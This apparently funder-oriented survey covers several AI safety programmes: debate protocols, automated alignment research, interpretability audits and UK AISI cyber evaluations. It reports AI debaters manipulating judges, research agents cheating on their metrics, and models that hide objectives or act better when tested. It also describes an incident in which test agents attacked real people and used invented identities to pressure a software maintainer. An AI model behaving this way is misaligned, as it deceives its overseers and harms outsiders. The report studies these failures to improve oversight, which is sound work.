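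The research covers several fields, including debate and other forms of oversight, the mathematics of how neural networks learn, and the stable "personas" that models pick up from human writing. The founders don't think any single line of research is very likely to succeed, but they hope one can fill gaps in another. For example, learning theory might show when during training a model's behaviour is easiest to influence, and oversight methods might show which way to push it. They would also find it useful to get good evidence that alignment is harder than the AI companies expect.

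Three of the seven founders (Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts) came from the British government, and the others came from Timaeus. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving called the institute his favourite job to date and wrote that he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He still thinks many safety researchers at AI companies would do more good in government. His departure is therefore poor evidence that governments can't do this work, although it shows how much a public programme can depend on a few people.

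Resolution could make that problem worse. Its founders acknowledge that they will compete with other new organisations for experienced researchers, and they don't currently plan to train people who need much supervision.

### Debate between AI systems

Irving has worked on debate longer than on any other line of research. He proposed it in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, when all three worked at OpenAI. One AI system answers a question and a second tries to show that the answer is wrong. They take turns arguing, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that both systems learn to be honest.

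*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large piece of software. The critic says that one function gives a wrong result. The code's author defends the function by tracing the calculation, and the critic then challenges a single step that relies on a shared code library. After a few more exchanges, they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

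If an argument is six levels deep and every claim rests on ten smaller ones, it contains a million elementary claims, but the judge has to follow only one path through the argument and rule on one claim at the end.

The 2018 paper framed this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. A judge with limited time can check answers to problems in the class NP by reading a single written proof. If the same judge watches two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that almost all computer scientists believe to be much larger. In chess, for example, proving that White can force a win means considering an astronomical number of possible games, but if both players are perfect, watching one game is enough. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is always right about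 the last small claim.

#### Arguments too tangled to check

Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, tested the idea with people in place of AI systems. The people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the solution. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop them, but one still worked. The dishonest debater would give a long, plausible argument with a flaw that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and couldn't answer when asked where it was.

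The obfuscated arguments problem arises when an honest debater knows that an argument's conclusion is wrong but not which step fails. If one step in 100 is false, the debater has to challenge a step at random and has a 1 percent chance of picking the false one. The 2018 theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the flaw.

One remedy was to make debaters write out their whole argument in steps that a person could judge. This lets an honest debater win with reasonable effort, but it loses most of debate's efficiency because the debaters can no longer go straight to the disputed point.

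#### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead gave the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and divides the case for its answer into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the number is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

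The estimator no longer has to find the flaw in the 100-step argument. It can give every step a 99 percent chance of being true. If the chances are independent, the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance of being sound (0.99¹⁰⁰). The prover can't object, because it can't locate the flaw either and so can't name a step whose probability is clearly wrong.

The same tactic also defeats some honest arguments. A prover whose argument needs all 100 of its true steps could face the same estimates and lose. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, meaning those where small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the verdict on the main one. An argument that a program is reliable can be stable if it draws on many overlapping tests, because it still holds if a few of them turn out to be uninformative.

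The theorem shows that an honest prover can win against any estimator when the argument is stable. It also shows that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is unstable, using not much more computation than the prover. The protocol therefore rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting wrong ones. This is the right priority for a safety method, but it may exclude much useful work, and nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

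The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using each claim's probability given other claims. The corrected definition uses each claim's overall probability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since offered a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. It also points out that the prover-estimator guarantees hold only on average, and for a weaker kind of equilibrium than earlier protocols achieved.

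#### What happens with real models

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, and a theorem about equilibria is useful only if training reaches them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator games, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. The result shows that good incentives in theory don't guarantee good strategies after training, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, and better training might avoid the problem.

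Tests of simpler debates have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, which found that debate helped judges when the debaters could see a text that the judges could not, but that short debates without full access to the text didn't help. In another earlier experiment, training debaters against a weaker AI judge made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to manipulate the judge. In the paper's own experiment, people corrected their judgements after watching debates, but weaker AI judges did not. This is encouraging for using debate to help people judge, but large-scale training needs far more verdicts than people can supply.

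The back-and-forth may not add much either. On code and logic problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and removing later rebuttals made almost no difference. A single good critique takes less compute than a debate, but it doesn't provide the step-by-step narrowing that the theory depends on. Irving said in 2026 that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns, so these experiments may be weak evidence about far more capable debaters.

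Some evidence suggests that truth has an advantage in debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) found that models persuaded judges best when defending what they appeared to believe. But the models could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments for the opposite side, which is a bad sign if elaborate arguments impress judges.

A working protocol would be only part of an argument that a system is safe. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also requires the people judging to give good answers, training to explore enough of the model's possible behaviour, and training to continue while the model is in use. Even then, the argument covers only low-stakes settings, where a single mistake isn't a disaster. Irving himself says the field still has no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

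### AI systems as alignment researchers

Resolution's plan depends on AI systems doing much of the research, and in 2026 there is evidence that they can do some of it cheaply. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of Claude agents a problem that resembles human supervision of a smarter AI: how to train a strong model using only the unreliable labels of a weak one. They scored methods by the share of the performance gap recovered:

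PGR = (trained model's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score here is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60 percent and the best possible score is 80 percent, a model that reaches 70 percent has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. They did much better when the researchers gave each one a different starting direction, because otherwise they all converged on a few similar ideas.

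The gains didn't transfer reliably. Of two methods that the researchers tried on new tasks, one worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other failed on coding. When they tried a method with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted the method poorly. The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, for example, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, which let them score well without solving the supervision problem.

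In a later study, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. It closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. On deception it averaged 85 percent, against 20 percent for six experienced researchers working under the same rules. The comparison favours Claude because it could test and revise more than 150 attempts, while the people had up to eight hours and could not revise. The best human proposal also scored much closer to Claude's than the human average did.

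A more practical test used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap, while Anthropic's full training process closed 72 percent in the released model. Sonnet 5's solution used about 2,000 training examples, which Anthropic says made it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the normal process. If results like this hold up, safety training could become much cheaper, and developers would have less reason to cut back on it. But Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts.

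#### Why progress is hard to grade

Both experiments gave the agents a score to improve. Anthropic chose such problems partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned that automated research is more dangerous where only fallible human judgement can assess it. Many of the most important questions can only be assessed that way. A developer can't give a very capable model the opportunity to seize control just to see whether it would try, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much that evidence proves.

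Combining the evidence is difficult even if each piece is sound. Suppose ten studies each have a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and all ten miss the model when it is false, the chance is at least 10 percent. Studies by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share such assumptions. They may also contain mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as a test file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for deception, and there may be far too many studies for anyone to read carefully.

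Other sciences correct such mistakes by trial and error. Physicists believed for decades that an invisible medium carried light, until better experiments showed they were wrong. But with a sufficiently dangerous AI system, the first clear evidence of a mistake might be a catastrophe.

Irving and Pfau helped write this warning and then founded Resolution, which depends on automated research. Their main answer is mathematical proof, but it only partly solves the problem. Software that checks proofs would probably have rejected the faulty prover-estimator theorem, but it could not have supplied the better definition of stability. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

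Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to measure the danger. Researchers could give agents the early records of a finished project and compare their conclusions with the known result, provided the project ended after the agents' training cutoff. They could also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many another team finds. These tests don't require a frontier developer's cooperation, so a state or foundation could pay for them now.

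### Whether outside research matters

AI companies have the most capable models and most of the computing power, so outside grants may achieve little. When Irving left DeepMind for the British government in 2023, he thought most of the safety research he would have wanted to do belonged inside the companies. Some work clearly does, such as experiments that repeat a frontier model's full training process. Wen and colleagues' failure to reproduce their gains in a production model also suggests that discoveries made on the small models most outsiders use may not transfer. Resolution's founders concede that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models.

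Irving now calls his earlier view a mistake. He argues that the companies have concentrated on a narrow range of mostly experimental methods, partly because experiments have worked so well for building more capable systems. They do hardly any theory, which requires little access to their models. They also already employ so many safety researchers that one more adds less there than elsewhere. Resolution's founders had another reason not to join a company. If they find alignment very difficult, they will be freer to say so publicly.

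OpenAI makes a similar case for outside work in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced its contribution to the Alignment Project. It says companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no special advantage in many other kinds. It also wants some research to be useful even if today's main methods stop working. Irving and OpenAI both have reasons to say this, since Irving needs donations and OpenAI gets good publicity for a sum that is tiny by its standards. Still, it is telling that a frontier developer doesn't claim its own safety team is enough.

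Coefficient Giving now pays for extra computing power and higher salaries, which narrows the companies' advantage but doesn't guarantee access to their best models. Resolution expects companies to keep some of these models from outsiders who lack strong security, and sometimes to be unable to share them at all. Its founders wanted a large organisation partly because it can spread the cost of security over many projects.

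The case for outside research is strongest where researchers can find errors or obstacles without a frontier model. In work on debate, for example, three people who work at universities in California and Texas found and repaired the mistake in the prover-estimator theorem. The case is weaker for methods whose value depends on how they perform in a very large model, because an outsider can show that such a method is promising but needs a developer to try it.

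## Interpretability research

Outsiders' lack of access to the best models matters most in interpretability, because it studies the inside of a particular model. Most safety tests measure what a model writes or does. A model that could recognise a test might pass by behaving well until the test was over. Interpretability researchers hope to catch such a model by examining the calculations behind its answers.

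### Neurons, activations and features

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Most layers contain thousands of small calculating units called neurons. In outline, each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The output, called the neuron's activation, is a single number that shows how strongly the neuron responds at that point in the text. The model multiplies the activation by a fixed list of numbers belonging to that neuron and adds the result to a running total, which later layers use.

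Early work suggested that researchers couldn't read a model's activations like a list of topics, because a single neuron could respond to unrelated concepts. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and unrelated concepts end up sharing them.

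A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A common version minimises this quantity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ), where x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Each feature has a nonnegative strength f and a pattern d, the set of activations the feature stands for. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

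If two neurons have activations (3, 4) and an autoencoder has three features with patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder could use the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, or the third alone at strength 5. Both options reproduce (3, 4) exactly, but with λ set to 1 the penalty is 7 for the pair and 5 for the single feature, which favours the third feature. Activations that looked like a mixture of two things can then be described more simply as one, such as "legal contracts".

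The penalty can also discard useful information. If the activations change slightly, to (3.1, 3.9), the description with the lowest loss still uses only the third feature and omits the small difference. This is harmless if the difference is noise, but the difference could be the sign of deception that a researcher was looking for.

Real autoencoders handle thousands of numbers at a time and have tens of thousands of features or more. Researchers or AI systems label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

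### The hidden-objective audit

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether such tools can expose a hidden goal, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in reward models, the models that predict human approval during training. They also trained it to conceal this goal. One symptom was that it recommended bottled water too often. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal.

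*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts an exercise in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and search its training data found it. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not.

The fourth team lacked access to both the model's internals and its training data, so its failure doesn't show that lacking the internals was the cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that the successful audits relied on samples of the training data. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck.

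People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave it to AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a single agent found the goal 13 percent of the time, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. These rates may be somewhat too high, since Anthropic used the same game to develop the agents.

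#### When talking to the model works better

*AuditBench* tested the tools on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the copies not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each copy 16 times with each set of tools. An examination counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

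| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers | Control of the raw text | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages | Control of the raw text | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text | Control of the raw text | 58.0% |
| Pushing its activations towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another AI model to generate many varied prompts. Without those prompts, they did no better than chat. Sparse autoencoders added little overall, although on one set of models they raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8. Generating openings for the model's answers revealed the same bias in 15 runs.

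Part of the problem was that the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In models that cheated on coding problems, the autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic questions and missed the cheating. A better model might make better use of the same evidence. The investigator also couldn't search the training data, which had helped so much in the earlier audit. However, on the models with the most persistent concealment, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

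#### What a funder can do without access

A grant can pay for people and tools as good as those of the three winning teams, but it can't buy the weights or training data of a model whose owner won't share them. A charity can only ask for these, while a state can require access by law or contract. Some frontier developers have begun to let in outside assessors voluntarily.

*AuditBench* suggests that asking a developer for less than a model's weights might still achieve a good deal. The tools that did best need only more control over the model than an ordinary chat window gives. A developer could provide that control over a monitored connection while keeping the model on its own computers. This would be easier to agree to than handing over a copy, though it would not replace a search of the training data.

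### Setbacks for sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders before it tested whether they beat simpler methods at a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at the company compared them with linear probes at detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. A linear probe for this task is the weighted sum of the model's activations that best separates labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests.

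The probe worked almost perfectly, including on kinds of jailbreak missing from its training examples. A detector built on one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One built on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations also did worse on the new jailbreaks. The autoencoder had apparently lost some of the information that mattered, as it did with the small difference in the two-neuron example.

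Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a separate study, also found that they had no consistent advantage over simple baselines. Anthropic has continued this research, and its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* include a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

The unfavourable comparison with probes matters less for finding unknown aims in a new model, which is the most important use here. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for, and nobody has such examples of an unknown aim. Autoencoders can help researchers decide where to look, and Smith and colleagues still found them useful for that. Their autoencoders exposed accidental differences in punctuation between the harmful and harmless requests, which a probe could have detected instead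 of harmful intent.

Interpretability tools can suggest false ideas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead fish responding to human emotions. The paper describes similar results in AI, where sparse autoencoders and other popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Funders could require researchers to run every method on such a network as a control, which would be a cheap safeguard.

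### The return to neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field was wrong to give up on neurons. He reexamined the evidence for superposition and concluded that he and his colleagues had misread it. For example, a neuron thought to respond to both cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI put the interpretable share at about 1.7 percent, using an older model and weaker tools.

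Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from neurons that grow by association. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it a random mixture. The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and on how many weak activations the researcher ignores.

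Other groups have reached compatible results with different measurements. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that descriptions of a model's workings in terms of neurons can be as sparse as those that use autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. The connection is clear from what the neuron adds to the output, which is "John" both times, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled.

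*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's follow-up, tested whether descriptions of neurons predict when they fire. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. The second model was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. Switching off the weakest 92 percent of activations in the main group of neurons raised the prediction error of the model being studied by only 2.9 percent.

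That last result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the exercise on 23 open models with the same limit on added error. Larger models needed many more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed to process each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron were correctly labeled, someone would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce a decision.

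Several established researchers doubt that much has changed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the post is little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how top models work. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since Hilton is talking about whole models and Cammarata about their parts.

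Neurons appeal to funders mainly because they come with the model, whereas an autoencoder has to be trained first, at an up-front cost that Smith and colleagues describe as major. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. This is useful evidence that cheap interpretability tools can work, though most of it comes from models that researchers had altered on purpose.

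### What open models allow, and what they don't

Almost all of these experiments used open-weight models, and a small grant could pay for most of them. A model with 35 billion parameters takes up about 70 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it just fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. If such a chip rents for $3 an hour, the $12,000 that MATS budgeted for each fellow's computing in summer 2026 would pay for 4,000 hours. A model with a trillion parameters takes at least 25 such chips at the same precision, which a university group could rent for short periods.

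Funders can also pay once for tools that anyone can use. Goodfire published autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B, and *AuditBench* used them. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used Llama to rebuild the model from the hidden-objective audit and released it with its training data. Outsiders can now practise an audit that only invited teams could attempt before.

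Open models are also worth studying in their own right because anyone can misuse them. Before releasing a model, some developers try to make it forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly forgotten material useful for cyberattacks, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This finding would help a government decide how far to trust such safeguards, and the study did not require a frontier developer's cooperation.

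Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model this way, or a released one whose weights are secret. Even open-weight developers mostly keep their training data private, although a few, such as the makers of OLMo, publish it. Comparing a model before and after a stage of training also requires both versions. Nobody outside the companies knows how well results from open models carry over to secret designs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks that at least some of the neuron work should transfer directly. This is plausible, but only the developers can check it.

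Developers also have a commercial reason to want this research, because understanding a model can help them improve it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it. A deal could give Goodfire's researchers better models to study, but the field could also lose an independent group. A funder can reduce this risk by requiring grantees to publish their tools as they go.

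### From a finding to a decision

Anthropic has used interpretability in audits before releasing models, though there is little public evidence that interpretability has changed a release. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic checked the model for hidden goals, flattery and other problems. Its AI investigator, which can use interpretability tools, found some notable behaviours in real models, but Anthropic doesn't separate the contribution of those tools from that of ordinary conversation.

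Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, is a clearer case. Anthropic's researchers found internal signals associated with recognising a test, and when they suppressed these signals the model behaved somewhat worse, which showed that ordinary tests had made it look a little better than it was. Anthropic judged the remaining problems acceptable and released the model. No developer appears to have publicly cited an interpretability finding as its reason for holding a model back.

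By January 2026 Anthropic was testing the audit itself by running a lighter version on three models trained to sabotage its staff's work and two harmless ones. The sabotaging models did not try to avoid detection, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the audit would catch a model that did.

A better detector lowers risk only if somebody acts on what it finds. Suppose a new model has a 2 percent chance of a dangerous hidden aim, and a method catches 80 percent of such aims. If the developer acts on half of the true warnings, and its response works half the time, the risk falls from 2 percent to 1.6 percent. A method that caught every such aim would lower the risk only to 1.5 percent. Persuading the developer to act on every true warning from the original method would lower it to 1.2 percent.

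False alarms make warnings less persuasive. If the same method also flags 10 percent of sound models, only about one warning in seven is real, and a company facing an expensive delay could reasonably argue for carrying on. Cutting false alarms to 1 percent would make about three warnings in five real. False alarms are already a problem in practice. In *AuditBench*, when the investigator pushed models' activations towards honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have.

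The response to a warning can also fail. Retraining the model until the warning disappears may teach it to evade the detector while keeping its aim. Similarly, when Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, the hidden behaviours survived, and stronger training of this kind made them harder to find. Developers can guard against this by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only for a final check. If they plan to publish the weights, they need to make that check before release, because they can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

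## Government institutes that test AI models

A developer that audits its own model also decides what to do about the results. Public institutes let governments check models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, also opened in 2023. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

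The institutes mainly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation might test whether a model can break into a computer network when told to, or whether it does such things unasked. In September 2026, for example, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

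### One evaluation from start to finish

In November 2026, AISI tested whether OpenAI's newest model could take over a company's network without human help, and reported the result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Anyone can test an open-weight model, as AISI did in 2026 with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But an institute needs the developer's consent to test a closed model, and AISI's arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI let AISI test a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November. The model went on sale four days later.

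AISI ran the model without its cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make a model refuse to help with hacking. The public never gets the model in this state, but AISI wants to know what it could do because safeguards can fail, and a thief who copied the weights could remove them.

AISI's early cyber tests were mostly hacking puzzles adapted from public competitions. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these puzzles were too simple and took little account of how defenders monitor a network. AISI now also builds cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks where a model has to plan an attack and carry out many steps in a row.

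Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The work took five months. AISI planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so a model can succeed there only by finding a weakness the designers didn't intend.

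Then come the runs. A model behaves differently each time, so AISI repeats the test.

| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, all twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost around $2,000, so almost all the money for a test like this goes to the staff who build it and study the results.

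Institutes have to read what a model did as well as count its successes, because a model that wins by a shortcut hasn't shown the skill being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A single run can last many hours, and AISI has released a tool called Transect that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to read closely. On Zero Energy, AISI's analysis found that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Earlier models had mostly applied known techniques.

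AISI published its report on 1 December, two weeks after the launch. It agreed with OpenAI that both models meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the highest in the company's safety framework. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on risky requests and extra vetting for customers who want fewer restrictions. It is unclear how far AISI's test influenced those safeguards, because OpenAI had only four days between the end of testing and the launch.

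### How much twelve successes prove

Twelve successes in twelve runs are unlikely to be luck. A model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve (0.78¹²), so the true rate is probably higher than 78 percent.

The same arithmetic makes failure less informative. A model with a 22 percent success rate would have the same 5 percent chance of failing twelve times in a row, and a 22 percent success rate could be enough for a criminal. At $168 an attempt, one success would cost about $760 on average, although on a real network each failure gives defenders another chance to notice. AISI calls its Zero Energy results a floor on what the models can do, and acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts. Separate AISI work found that raising the computing limit changes how capable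 a model appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

In other ways the test was easier than a real attack. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team monitoring and responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can spread through a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version.

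Tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay hard for some time, but two models solved it on first use. AISI also measures the length of cyber task, in human expert time, that models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded even that pace, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A range like Zero Energy takes five months to build, and at the 4.7-month rate the length slightly more than doubles in that time, so a range designed to challenge today's best model will be too easy by the time it is finished.

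### When the test is the hazard

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents had gone beyond the exercise and taken action against real people and organisations on the internet.

AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

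AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as was common practice, so they hadn't escaped from anything. It had also turned off the developers' filters. Some task prompts contained an error that made the exercise look impossible to solve by legitimate means. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch a test as it ran. It is now adding such monitoring and tightening its controls on internet access. In November it ran Zero Energy with no internet connection.

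A testing institute handles the most capable models with their protections removed, so its budget has to cover strong security. AISI is probably the best-staffed institute of its kind, yet two of its most important tests in 2026 contained setup errors. A government that founds a cheap institute should expect more such errors.

### London and Washington

AISI has more than 100 technical staff. DSIT, the British government department it belongs to, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029/30 (DSIT 2025). DSIT describes the £60 million as enough to maintain current operations, but it is a 9 percent cut before inflation, and AISI's tests go out of date faster every year.

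The American institute has far less money, although the United States has most of the frontier developers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now fills in. The institute has stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

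Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Both could happen. An institute that reports only in private can still warn the military or power companies, but outsiders can't judge whether its tests are any good.

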